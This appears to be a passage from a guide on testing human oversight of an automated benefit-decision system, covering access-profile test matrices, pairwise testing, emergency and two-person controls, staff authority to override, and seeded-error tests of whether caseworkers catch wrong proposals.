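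## Testing the functions under each access profile

The supervisor can decide the cases in her queue only if her account permits it, and a caseworker can escalate a case only if her account includes that function. A function can therefore pass every test described so far and still be missing for the person who needs it, or open to someone who shouldn't have it.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

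Most business software assigns permissions through *role-based access control*. Software companies and researchers long used the term for rather different designs. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) combined them into the NIST model, named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) worked out the details in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, and the model became an American national standard in 2004.

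In this model, a *user* is a person and a *role* is a job function, such as caseworker. A *permission* is approval to perform an operation on an object, for example to change the amount in a case. The administrator attaches permissions to roles and then assigns roles to people. When the trainee becomes a caseworker, the administrator only has to swap one role for another. A person with several roles has the permissions of all of them.

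A *session* starts when a user logs in and activates some or all of her roles. The roles active at any moment determine what she can do. A role can also *inherit* another role's permissions. The supervisor's role inherits the caseworker's permissions, so the administrator doesn't have to list them twice. The administrator's own role doesn't need to inherit any of them, because running the software doesn't involve deciding applications.

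*Separation of duties* keeps one person from carrying out a sensitive task alone. Its static form limits which roles a person may hold, for example by forbidding anyone to hold three of the four roles involved in purchasing. The dynamic form lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them at the same time. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor. She must close her own cash drawer before she can act as supervisor and approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer.

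### Why an administrator's test proves little

When a caseworker saves a new amount, the software checks whether any active role in her session permits the change. This check always succeeds for an administrator with every permission, so a tester using that account can miss a field that is greyed out for the caseworker. An office that separates duties well may instead bar the administrator from changing amounts, and a failed override from that account is then no evidence of a problem for caseworkers.

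Many programs check permissions twice, once when they display the screen and again when the server receives the request, and the two checks can give different results. A caseworker may see a working field, enter 538 euros and get an error when she saves. The trainee may see no field, although the server would accept a change from her account if she opened the right web address. The tester therefore has to follow each permitted action through to the saved case, and try each forbidden one even when the screen has no button for it.

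Real accounts also gain roles over the years. A caseworker who once stood in for the supervisor may still hold the supervisor's role, so an override that works for her may fail for a new colleague. The tester should use a fresh account with only the caseworker's role, then compare the real accounts with it.

### The matrix of 120 combinations

The office has five profiles and six functions. A case can be open, locked because a colleague is working on it, already paid, or open while the system is degraded (slow or returning errors). That makes 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations, and each needs an expected result, allowed or refused. The office should derive these results from its own rules before anyone looks at the software's settings, because expected results copied from the settings can't show where the settings break the rules.

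The table lists the states in which each person may use each function. Non-use here means deciding a single case without opening the proposal.

| Function | Trainee | Caseworker | Supervisor | Administrator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | None | Open, degraded | Open, locked, degraded | None | None |
| Override | None | Open, degraded | Open, locked, degraded | None | None |
| Reversal | None | Paid | Paid | None | None |
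| Non-use | None | Open, degraded | Open, locked, degraded | None | None |
| Stop | All | All | All | All | All |
| Escalation | All | All | All | All | All |

This gives 57 combinations that the software should allow and 63 that it should refuse. The supervisor can take over a locked case because a colleague may have gone home and left it open the evening before a payment run. Nobody can override a paid case, because changing it requires a reversal.

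Stopping and escalating don't change any amount, so everyone is allowed to do both in every state. These 40 combinations are worth testing even if they look simple, because a programmer could easily have put the escalation button on the editing screen, which won't open while a colleague has the case locked.

*Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017) defines *privilege leakage* as someone being able to do what the rules forbid, and *privilege blocking* as the software refusing a legitimate action. Security tests tend to focus on leakage, but blocking is at least as serious for human oversight. If a caseworker can't enter 538, a family is left 126 euros short every month. When the software correctly refuses an action, it should leave the case unchanged and show the person whom to ask instead.

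### Pairwise testing and its gaps

The whole matrix takes ten hours at five minutes per combination. If the tester also compares working at home with working in the office, laptops with tablets, and payment days with other days, there are 960 combinations, which would take 80 hours.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every pair of values from two different factors appears in at least one run. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a program that has to work with two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests contain every pair.

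In the benefit office, five profiles and six functions form 30 pairs. Each run can test only one of them, so the tester needs at least 30 runs. Thirty are also enough if she spreads the four states like this:

| Function | Trainee | Caseworker | Supervisor | Administrator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Open | Locked | Paid | Degraded | Open |
| Override | Locked | Paid | Degraded | Open | Locked |
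| Reversal | Paid | Degraded | Open | Locked | Paid |
| Non-use | Degraded | Open | Locked | Paid | Degraded |
| Stop | Open | Locked | Paid | Degraded | Open |
| Escalation | Locked | Paid | Degraded | Open | Locked |

Every row and column contains all four states, so no pair is missing. Thirty runs can still cover every pair after the tester adds the three extra factors, and they take 2.5 hours instead of 80 hours.

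Suppose that overrides fail only for caseworkers and only while the system is degraded, because the caseworker's screen waits for a proposal that never arrives. The fault appears only when a test combines three values, namely the override function, the caseworker profile and the degraded state. The 30 runs include a caseworker's override of a paid case, a supervisor's override while the system is degraded, and a caseworker's attempt at a reversal while it is degraded. All three give the expected result, so the office doesn't discover the fault until the system is degraded and caseworkers need to override it.

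Comparing the two tables shows a bigger gap. The only override by a caseworker in the 30 runs is on a paid case, where the software should refuse it. None of the runs tests a disregard or a reversal in a state where the office allows it, so a program that refused every reversal would pass. The tester could rearrange the states to close this gap, but any set of 30 runs tests each person's use of each function in only one state.

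Hu and colleagues avoid this by treating permissions and refusals differently. They test every condition for granting access separately and use combinations only to reduce the number of refusals tested. The office would need 80 runs, taking six hours and 40 minutes: all 57 permitted combinations, plus 23 runs that cover the pairs among the refusals. Because the matrix is so small, the time saved is hardly worth the risk, and the office should run all 120 combinations. It can then use pairwise testing for extras such as the tablets.

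Decent evidence supports pairwise testing as a low-effort first pass. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report on ten commercial projects in which one team chose its tests by hand and another used pairwise testing on the same application. The pairwise teams found every defect the other teams found, and in five projects they found more.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, warn that testing only pairs of values may miss 10 to 40% of a system's faults, or more. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. These figures come from software in general, but access rules usually combine a person, an action and a state, so faults that need three values are probably more common in them.

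### Checking the rules themselves

An office can also look for mistakes in its access rules before anyone logs in. In *model checking*, which Hu and colleagues describe, a specialist translates the rules into a formal model and adds requirements such as "a trainee never changes an amount". A program then checks whether any situation the model allows would break a requirement.

Testing under each access profile is good at finding circular rules. Suppose that a large override needs a supervisor's approval, that the supervisor can approve only an unlocked case, and that a case unlocks only once the override has taken effect. Each rule sounds reasonable, so somebody reading them one at a time could easily miss that together they prevent every large override.

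A model checker finds only violations of requirements that someone has written down. *Mutation testing* helps to find missing requirements. The tester changes one rule from "allow" to "refuse", or the reverse, and checks whether any requirement fails. Hu and colleagues give the example of a university where teachers can assign grades and students can receive them. Their three requirements detected the change to the teachers' rule but not the change to the students' rule. They could detect both after adding a requirement that all students can receive their grades.

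The benefit office can check its own tests in the same way, by withdrawing everyone's reversal permission in the copy of its software. All 30 pairwise runs would still pass, but the full matrix would fail in two places: the caseworker's and the supervisor's reversals of a paid case.

NIST's prototype *Access Control Policy Tool* can check a set of rules against stated requirements and generate tests from them. The software may not follow the rules even when they are correct, so a tester has to log in under each access profile and try the override and escalation functions.

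### Deputies, expired sessions and emergencies

Access rights are most likely to go wrong when somebody's role changes temporarily. Suppose a caseworker stands in for the supervisor for two weeks. If the office has a static separation between the two roles, so that nobody can hold both, the software blocks the assignment, leaving no deputy to handle escalated cases. If there is no separation, she can approve her own overrides.

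Dynamic separation doesn't prevent this. The deputy could enter 900 euros as a caseworker in the morning, then switch roles and approve the amount in the afternoon. If the supervisor's role inherits the caseworker's permissions, she can do both without switching. The office needs a case-level rule that nobody may approve an amount they entered themselves. The tester should try to break this rule within one session and again after a change of role. She should also check the deputy's permissions the day before the two weeks start and the day after they end.

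A session can expire before a user finishes an override. Suppose the software logs people out after 20 minutes without a click, and a caseworker spends 25 minutes reading a difficult file before she saves her override. She may lose her figure or, worse, see a confirmation even though the software saved nothing. An expired session can also delay a stop. If the supervisor needs a minute to log in again during the payment run described earlier, two more batches of ten payments reach the bank. The office could avoid this delay with a stop control that works without logging in again.

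The tester should also withdraw a role during a session and check when the change takes effect. If the administrator withdraws a role at 10:00, someone who logged in at 9:00 may keep the role's permissions until she logs out.

*Emergency access*, or "break-glass" access, gives a person extra permissions for a short time when the usual person can't act. Suppose a large override is waiting for approval on the evening before a payment run, and nobody can reach the supervisor or her deputy. A second caseworker opens the emergency account and gives a reason. The software alerts the supervisor and the auditor, and the permissions expire after an hour.

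The test should start with an ordinary caseworker at 18:30 who has to find the instructions herself, because an administrator who knows where they are would be far too quick. The tester measures how long the caseworker needs to complete the approval, and then checks four things:

- The account works when the normal login service is down.
- It gives no permissions beyond the intended ones.
- It expires after an hour, even in the middle of a session.
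- Somebody reviews the use the next day.

If staff need emergency access every week, their ordinary profiles are probably too narrow.

### Restarts and two-person checks

The office lets all five people stop the system, but it should let very few restart it. A needless restart may send out wrong payments that the office can't recover, which is worse than the delay from a needless stop. Before a restart, the office could require the supervisor to confirm that the amounts are right and the administrator to confirm the repair.

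Restarting needs its own tests because it isn't one of the six functions in the matrix. First, each of the five people tries it alone, which should fail. Then the supervisor and the administrator try it together.

The two people also have to be available. If the administrator works only in the mornings, a false alarm at 14:00 holds up the payments until the next day. Staff who remember such a delay may hesitate to press stop again, so an office that makes stopping easy should have a restart procedure that works whenever payments run.

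Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

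The benefit office has no such system. In an organisation that has one, a tester would try a single confirmation, two confirmations by the same person from different accounts, a confirmation followed by a rejection, and a confirmation by someone without the training. None of these should lead to action.

The EDPS guide on human oversight distinguishes sequential checks, in which a second person reviews the first one's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) doesn't clearly rule out sequential checks, but parallel checks are safer. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%, but if the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 10%. In practice, both reviewers look at the same blurred image, so the rate for even a parallel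 check will probably fall between the two.

The EDPS checklist goes further than Article 14(5) and suggests that more than one person should independently oversee any decision with legal effects. In the benefit office, a second check on all 1,000 applications, at six minutes each, would take another 100 staff hours a week. The office could reserve the second check for refusals and for demands that a family repay money.

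### How narrow permissions should be

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each person gets only the permissions her work requires. This limits the damage from mistakes and makes fraud harder, especially when combined with separation of duties, which aims to ensure that nobody can commit serious fraud without an accomplice. A caseworker who can override any amount could raise a friend's benefit, so a cautious security officer might want to reserve overrides for the supervisor.

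But the supervisor can settle about 50 cases a week and already receives 40. If the caseworkers spotted all 50 of the week's wrong proposals and had to pass them on, she could receive up to 90, and her backlog could grow by up to 40 a week. The caseworkers would probably start to let small errors through, so the extra security would end up harming the families concerned.

The office can instead set each permission according to how much harm a wrong use would do and whether anyone can undo it. Everyone can escalate, because a needless escalation takes only half an hour of the supervisor's time. Caseworkers can change an amount by up to 200 euros a month on their own, and the auditor checks a sample afterwards, so the mother's correction from 412 to 538 euros goes through at once. Larger increases need approval before payment, since the office may never get the money back. If the supervisor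 hasn't answered within two hours, a deputy decides.

A limit like this needs tests at 200 and 201 euros. The tester should also try to get around it by raising the same amount by 200 euros twice in a row.

### Testing authority

These tests all check permission and do not show whether a caseworker also has the authority to use a function. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) includes both authority and competence in its definition of human intervention. Gaube and colleagues also list authority separately from competence and responsibility in their scheme for describing human overseers.

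The Polish employment service's override function would probably have passed a functional test, although some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the algorithm's classifications. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software also recorded every change, and advisers were supposed to type a justification. The EDPS guide adds that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

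AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so advisers had reason to want changes. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on advisers' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Testing only by logging in and clicking mainly examines the technology.

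An office can reasonably record overrides and ask for reasons, because it has to be able to explain its decisions. But requiring reasons only from the person who disagrees with the system can discourage overrides, just as extra screens can.

The easiest way to test authority is to read the office's own documents. The EDPS checklist covers whether the task description explicitly mentions overriding, and whether staff can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The tester then compares these commitments with the targets and appraisal rules. Suppose a caseworker has to decide 50 cases in five hours, or six minutes each. If each override takes 200 seconds longer than an acceptance, four overrides put her over 13 minutes behind, which is more than two cases. If her appraisal counts only finished cases, it penalises her for overriding, even if the task description explicitly allows it.

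Interviews can reveal pressure that nobody has written down. Asking a caseworker whether she is allowed to override will usually get a yes, so it is better to ask about the last time she thought a proposal was wrong, what she did, and who heard about it. The interviewer should come from outside her line of management. In an office with four caseworkers, he also has to say that he can't promise anonymity, since a manager could guess who gave which answer.

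He can also ask managers and staff separately what would happen to a caseworker who changed 412 to 538 for good reasons if 412 later turned out to be correct. The EDPS guide names this as a situation that people fear, and the fear can keep them from overriding at all. If the manager answers "nothing" but three of the four caseworkers expect a bad appraisal, the office has a problem even if the manager is telling the truth.

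Unwritten expectations can strongly affect people's decisions. The EDPS guide describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

The most direct evidence is what has happened to people who used the function. The auditor can take the past year's overrides and stops, especially those that turned out to be mistaken, and check the later appraisals, shifts and contract renewals of the people who made them. There are too few people for a comparison of averages to be useful, and a caseworker with many overrides may have had a poor appraisal because many of them were careless. The auditor therefore has to read each case and ask whether the manager objected to the quality of the decision or to the caseworker's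 disagreement with the system. People who have left the office may speak more freely about this than current staff.

A drill can test the trainee's authority to stop the system. The office tells everyone that a drill will take place that month, but only the trainee and the tester know the day. The trainee presses stop on the copy of the software while the supervisor and the manager follow the run on their own screens. The tester notes whether they ask the trainee what she saw or why she didn't check with them first. Afterwards, the tester explains the exercise to everyone so nobody holds the stop against the trainee.

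If the office finds that its staff lack authority, changing their access profiles won't fix this. It might exclude the extra time that overrides take from the 50-case target, or have the manager put in writing that a reasonable override won't count against anyone if it proves wrong. A few months later, the interviewer can give the caseworkers the same scenario again to see whether they believe the new policy.

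## Testing whether people intervene when they should

A caseworker may have all the permissions she needs and a supportive manager, but still pay a family 412 euros instead of 538 because she did not notice the second child. The tests described so far would not reveal this, because in most of them the tester told people what to do. To learn whether caseworkers intervene unprompted, the office has to observe how they handle wrong proposals.

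Testers could wait for the system to make mistakes. The EDPS checklist suggests analysing a sample of decision logs, for example 10%. In the benefit office that means 100 cases a week, of which about five had a wrong proposal. To find those five, somebody has to decide all 100 again from the file, which takes 33 hours at 20 minutes each. A *seeded error* is a wrong output that a tester plants on purpose. Checking whether people catch it takes much less work because the tester already knows the right answer.

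While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published an article arguing that the Act should mandate tests of human oversight. Article 14 of the adopted Act doesn't mention such tests, so organisations have to rely on regulators' advice and on research.

### Why the override rate misleads

Overrides are easy to count, and the EDPS checklist lists "override frequency" as a possible performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. Suppose two caseworkers, Maria and Jonas, review the same 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50 proposals.

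| | Maria | Jonas | No overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | None |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct proposals rejected | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 | None |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Errors that remain | 10 missed + 10 new = 20 | 45 missed + 45 new = 90 | 50 |

Their override rates are identical, but Maria removes more than half of the errors and Jonas nearly doubles them. Someone who picked 50 proposals at random would catch two or three wrong ones on average, so Jonas is only slightly better than chance.

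The last row assumes that every rejection of a wrong proposal leads to the right amount and every rejection of a correct one leads to a wrong amount. In practice, Jonas might recalculate some of the 45 and get the system's figure again, which would take time but harm nobody. Under this assumption, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides reject wrong proposals. Correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. Maria's hit rate is 76 times her false-alarm rate, and Jonas's is about twice his.

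A target for the override rate would make things worse, because staff could meet a 5% target without finding a single error. A very low rate is equally hard to interpret, as with the Spanish police officers who kept 95% of VioGén's scores. The EDPS guide on human oversight calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which the override rate does not measure.

### Sensitivity and caution

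*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they report a difference.

Imagine that each proposal gives the caseworker a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct proposals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She rejects a proposal when the impression exceeds her personal threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two peaks is her *sensitivity*:

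d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. (A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.)

For Maria, d′ is 0.84 − (−2.31), or about 3.15. For Jonas, it is −1.28 − (−1.67), or about 0.39. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. If someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to each count before calculating the rates.

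Even an overseer with high sensitivity can become too suspicious, like the caseworkers in the earlier training example. If a lecture on the dangers of AI lowered Maria's threshold until she caught 95% of the wrong proposals, and her d′ stayed the same, her false-alarm rate would rise to about 6.6%. She would miss two or three wrong proposals and reject 63 correct ones, leaving about 66 errors in total instead of 20.

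An office that wants better oversight therefore has to know which of the two it needs to change. If d′ is low, caseworkers probably need more time, better training or a screen that shows the lease beside the rent. If d′ is high but they reject too rarely, making overrides less burdensome may be enough.

### Choosing the errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a seeded-error test that an office could largely copy. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones.

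Each planted error was at least two points off, and participants had to be able to verify it from the video. The researchers planted 34 errors but discarded eight, because the experts didn't clearly agree or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. The benefit office needs the same rule, because a caseworker who accepts 412 euros hasn't missed anything if the file contains no evidence of a second child.

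The planted errors should resemble those the system really makes, which the office can collect from past corrections and appeals. If most of those are under 50 euros, most of the planted ones should be too. A test made up of glaring mistakes would overstate how often people catch errors, because larger errors are easier to notice. Participants in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

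A planted error also needs the kind of support that a real one has. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

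The numbers are small, and the physicians judged which answers had support, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to guide a tester. If the system proposes 412 euros, its summary of the household also needs to list one child, because a summary that lists two would reveal the error.

Planted errors can look unrealistic, as some do in airport security. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images from their airport. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun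 lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Some may have learned to recognise the flaws, in which case the figure overstates how well they would find a real bomb. The benefit office can check for this by asking two experienced colleagues, who won't take the test, to pick out the planted cases from a mixed pile. If they do much better than chance without studying the files, the tester has to rework the planted ones.

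### Errors in the cases that people skip

Staff may check some outputs carefully and accept others with little scrutiny. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this problem in UK recruitment. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or responses of candidates who scored low on automated tools, although most employers using these tools believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions.

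In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The successful candidates may have had a genuine human review.

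A seeded-error test of that manager would find no problem if all the planted errors were among the green candidates. The tester has to plant a strong candidate with a red score. In the benefit office, the equivalent is an eligible family whose claim the system proposes to refuse. The tester should report the hit rate for refusals separately, because an average over all cases could hide a group that nobody checks.

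### Blinding, comparison, scoring and debriefing

Dong and colleagues told participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The planted scores looked like all the others on the screen. An employer that tests its own staff should probably be more open and announce that planted errors will occur in the coming months, without naming the days or cases. The person who prepares the errors should stay away from the caseworkers during the test. Whoever scores the decisions shouldn't know who made them or which proposals were wrong.

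The test also needs a comparison group. Suppose caseworkers reach the right amount in 60% of the cases with a wrong proposal. The proposal may have misled them, or the cases may be hard. If colleagues who see the same files without a proposal are right in 85%, the wrong proposal accounts for about 25 points of the shortfall. The tester can prepare each file in three versions, with a correct proposal, a wrong one and none, and rotate the versions among caseworkers so that nobody sees the same family twice.

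Before the test, the tester writes down the correct amount for every case, including those without a planted error. Proposals from a real week would include some unplanted mistakes, and a caseworker who caught one would otherwise be scored as raising a false alarm. Dong and colleagues left six scores out of their comparison because the AI itself had been too inaccurate. Using closed cases whose amounts a supervisor has verified avoids most of this problem.

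Catching an error takes several steps, and the score should show where people stop. The tester can record whether the caseworker opened the lease, expressed a doubt, changed the amount and got the new amount right. If she opened the lease and noted a doubt but still accepted the proposal, she may lack authority or time, and training her to recognise errors wouldn't help.

In the debriefing, the tester shows each caseworker the errors she missed and where the evidence was in the file, then asks what she had looked at. The tester also reveals the false alarms, so that caseworkers don't conclude that more suspicion is always better. Any planted case still in the software must be removed before the next payment run.

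### How many errors to plant

If caseworkers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the hit rate is 70%, but another 50 errors would have given a somewhat different result. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

| Planted errors | Caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40 to 89% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56 to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63 to 76% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors, so the office should decide what it needs to know before it chooses how many to plant. To be confident that caseworkers catch at least 60% of errors, it would need them to catch 37 out of 50, not 35. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% after a training course, it would need roughly 290 planted errors before the course and another 290 after it. Few offices could manage that, so most should test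 only for large improvements.

These figures treat the 50 errors as independent, which they aren't if only four caseworkers take the test. One caseworker may miss nearly every error while the others miss very few. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how similar each person's results are across errors. With 12.5 errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the 50 errors provide only as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 50 to 85%. Adding caseworkers helps more than giving the same four more cases.

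The figures for one person are even less precise. A caseworker who catches 9 of 12 errors has a hit rate of 75%, with an interval from 47 to 91%. At many airports, EU rules require remedial training for screeners whose hit rate on projected threats falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before returning to screening. The benefit office would have far too little data to do this fairly and should instead use the results to judge its procedures.

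The test also needs a large enough sample of correct proposals. If caseworkers reject 3 of 150, the false-alarm rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. At those rates, a normal week with 950 correct proposals could have about 6 to 54 needless rejections.

The ICO asks for much of this in its advice on human review. It expects organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy rate and the acceptable tolerance, but it doesn't specify the numbers.

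### Rare errors

At the usual error rate of 5%, a test needs 1,000 cases to include 50 errors, which takes 100 staff hours at six minutes per case. Putting the same 50 errors among only 200 cases would save 80 of those hours, but people search differently when a quarter of the cases are wrong.

The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that nothing was there.

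According to *XRIndex*, a paper on selecting baggage screeners, the rarity of threats changes screeners' threshold for reporting one but not their sensitivity (d′). If so, a test with many wrong proposals could still measure d′ correctly while overstating the hit rate in normal work. Take a caseworker whose d′ is 2. In a test where a quarter of the proposals are wrong, she might catch 84% of the errors and reject 16% of the correct proposals. In her normal work, where errors are rare, she raises her threshold and, with the same d′, might catch only 58% of the errors and reject 3.6% of the correct proposals. An office that reported the 84% to management would greatly overstate how many errors she normally catches.

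In some studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), however, rarity did change sensitivity. The paper's own experiments suggest that planting extra targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Students searched for a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T present in 10% of the trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the other Ts, with no increase in false alarms.

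The improvement was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and when all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. Similarly, if an office plants only errors that omit a child, its caseworkers may get better at catching those errors but not at catching incorrect rents. This is a good reason to vary the planted errors, although the students were searching for simple shapes on a screen, and Becker and colleagues leave open how far the result carries over to complex work.

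This also means that planting errors can inflate the hit rate a test measures. Adding 50 planted errors to a week that already has 50 real ones nearly doubles the error rate. Spreading them over five weeks, ten a week, raises it only from 5% to about 6%. For a realistic hit rate, the office should keep the error rate close to normal and accept a longer test. If it only wants to compare two screen designs, a short test with more errors may be enough, as long as the error rate is the same for both groups.

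### What tests of reliance have found

Participants in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, much closer to Jonas's than to Maria's. At these rates, a benefit office would catch 22 of its 50 wrong proposals and reject 95 correct ones.

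The participants changed only 21% of their own scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their score. The participants had scored each item before they saw the AI's score, so leaving their own unchanged meant rejecting the AI's opinion, not failing to override it. In the benefit office, by contrast, a caseworker who does nothing accepts the system's amount, which goes out unless they change it.

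Judgments of teaching quality are also partly subjective. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and the reference scores came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments. Caseworkers applying fixed rules might do better.

In the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the system's suggestions had a much stronger influence. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated, and its 30% error rate on those 40 mammograms was high. Comparing results for right and wrong suggestions also can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists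 would have misjudged unaided.

A trial in lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or 10%, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and made the diagnosis worse. This rate is still low, and it is more useful than the paper's figure of 0.2% of all observations because a pathologist can adopt a wrong prediction only when the AI displays one. The pathologists would probably have got some of the 120 wrong anyway, and those errors wouldn't count as harm from the AI.

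The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one planted errors in a system that radiologists had just learned to trust, while the other recorded a real model's natural errors. An office that wants its own figure will have to measure it.

### When the error is a pattern

In the Joint Research Centre study mentioned earlier, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each of the 1,411 professionals, from Italy and Germany, to make 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had done a sums task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

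One group decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI, they had tended to prefer women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women, and with the fair AI the gender difference disappeared. Discrimination by nationality persisted even with the fair AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

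Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The recommendations had a modest influence on each choice, but enough to change the overall result.

Finding this required comparing participants' totals with those of a group without AI. Checking whether a participant caught a particular error would not have revealed it, since either applicant in a pair might have been a reasonable choice. The benefit office could run a similar test on closed cases by making the proposals for single parents 5% too low. It would then compare the average amount that caseworkers award to single parents with the average from colleagues who see no proposals.

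### On a copy or in live work

Regulators disagree about where an office may plant errors. Spain's AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that an organisation can activate only in test environments. It warns that in live use the mode would be "an induction factor to a real error". It says deployers should use the mode before release and for training, with data and cases like those in production. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

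The EDPS checklist more broadly suggests injecting anomalies regularly whenever this is possible "without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals", and measuring the accuracy and speed of each response. It lists this under aids to vigilance, so the purpose is partly to keep operators attentive during ordinary work, which a yearly exercise on a copy would hardly do.

The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that their input is meaningful. Its brief description doesn't specify whether this should happen during live work.

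If the tester alters 50 real proposals and caseworkers miss 15, then 15 families will get the wrong amount unless a safeguard corrects it before payment, and safeguards can fail, as the test of the stop function showed. Testing on a copy removes this risk, but staff know that no family depends on the result. It also takes longer. With errors at their normal rate, the copy needs 1,000 extra cases and 100 hours of work, while adding 50 cases to the ordinary queue takes five hours.

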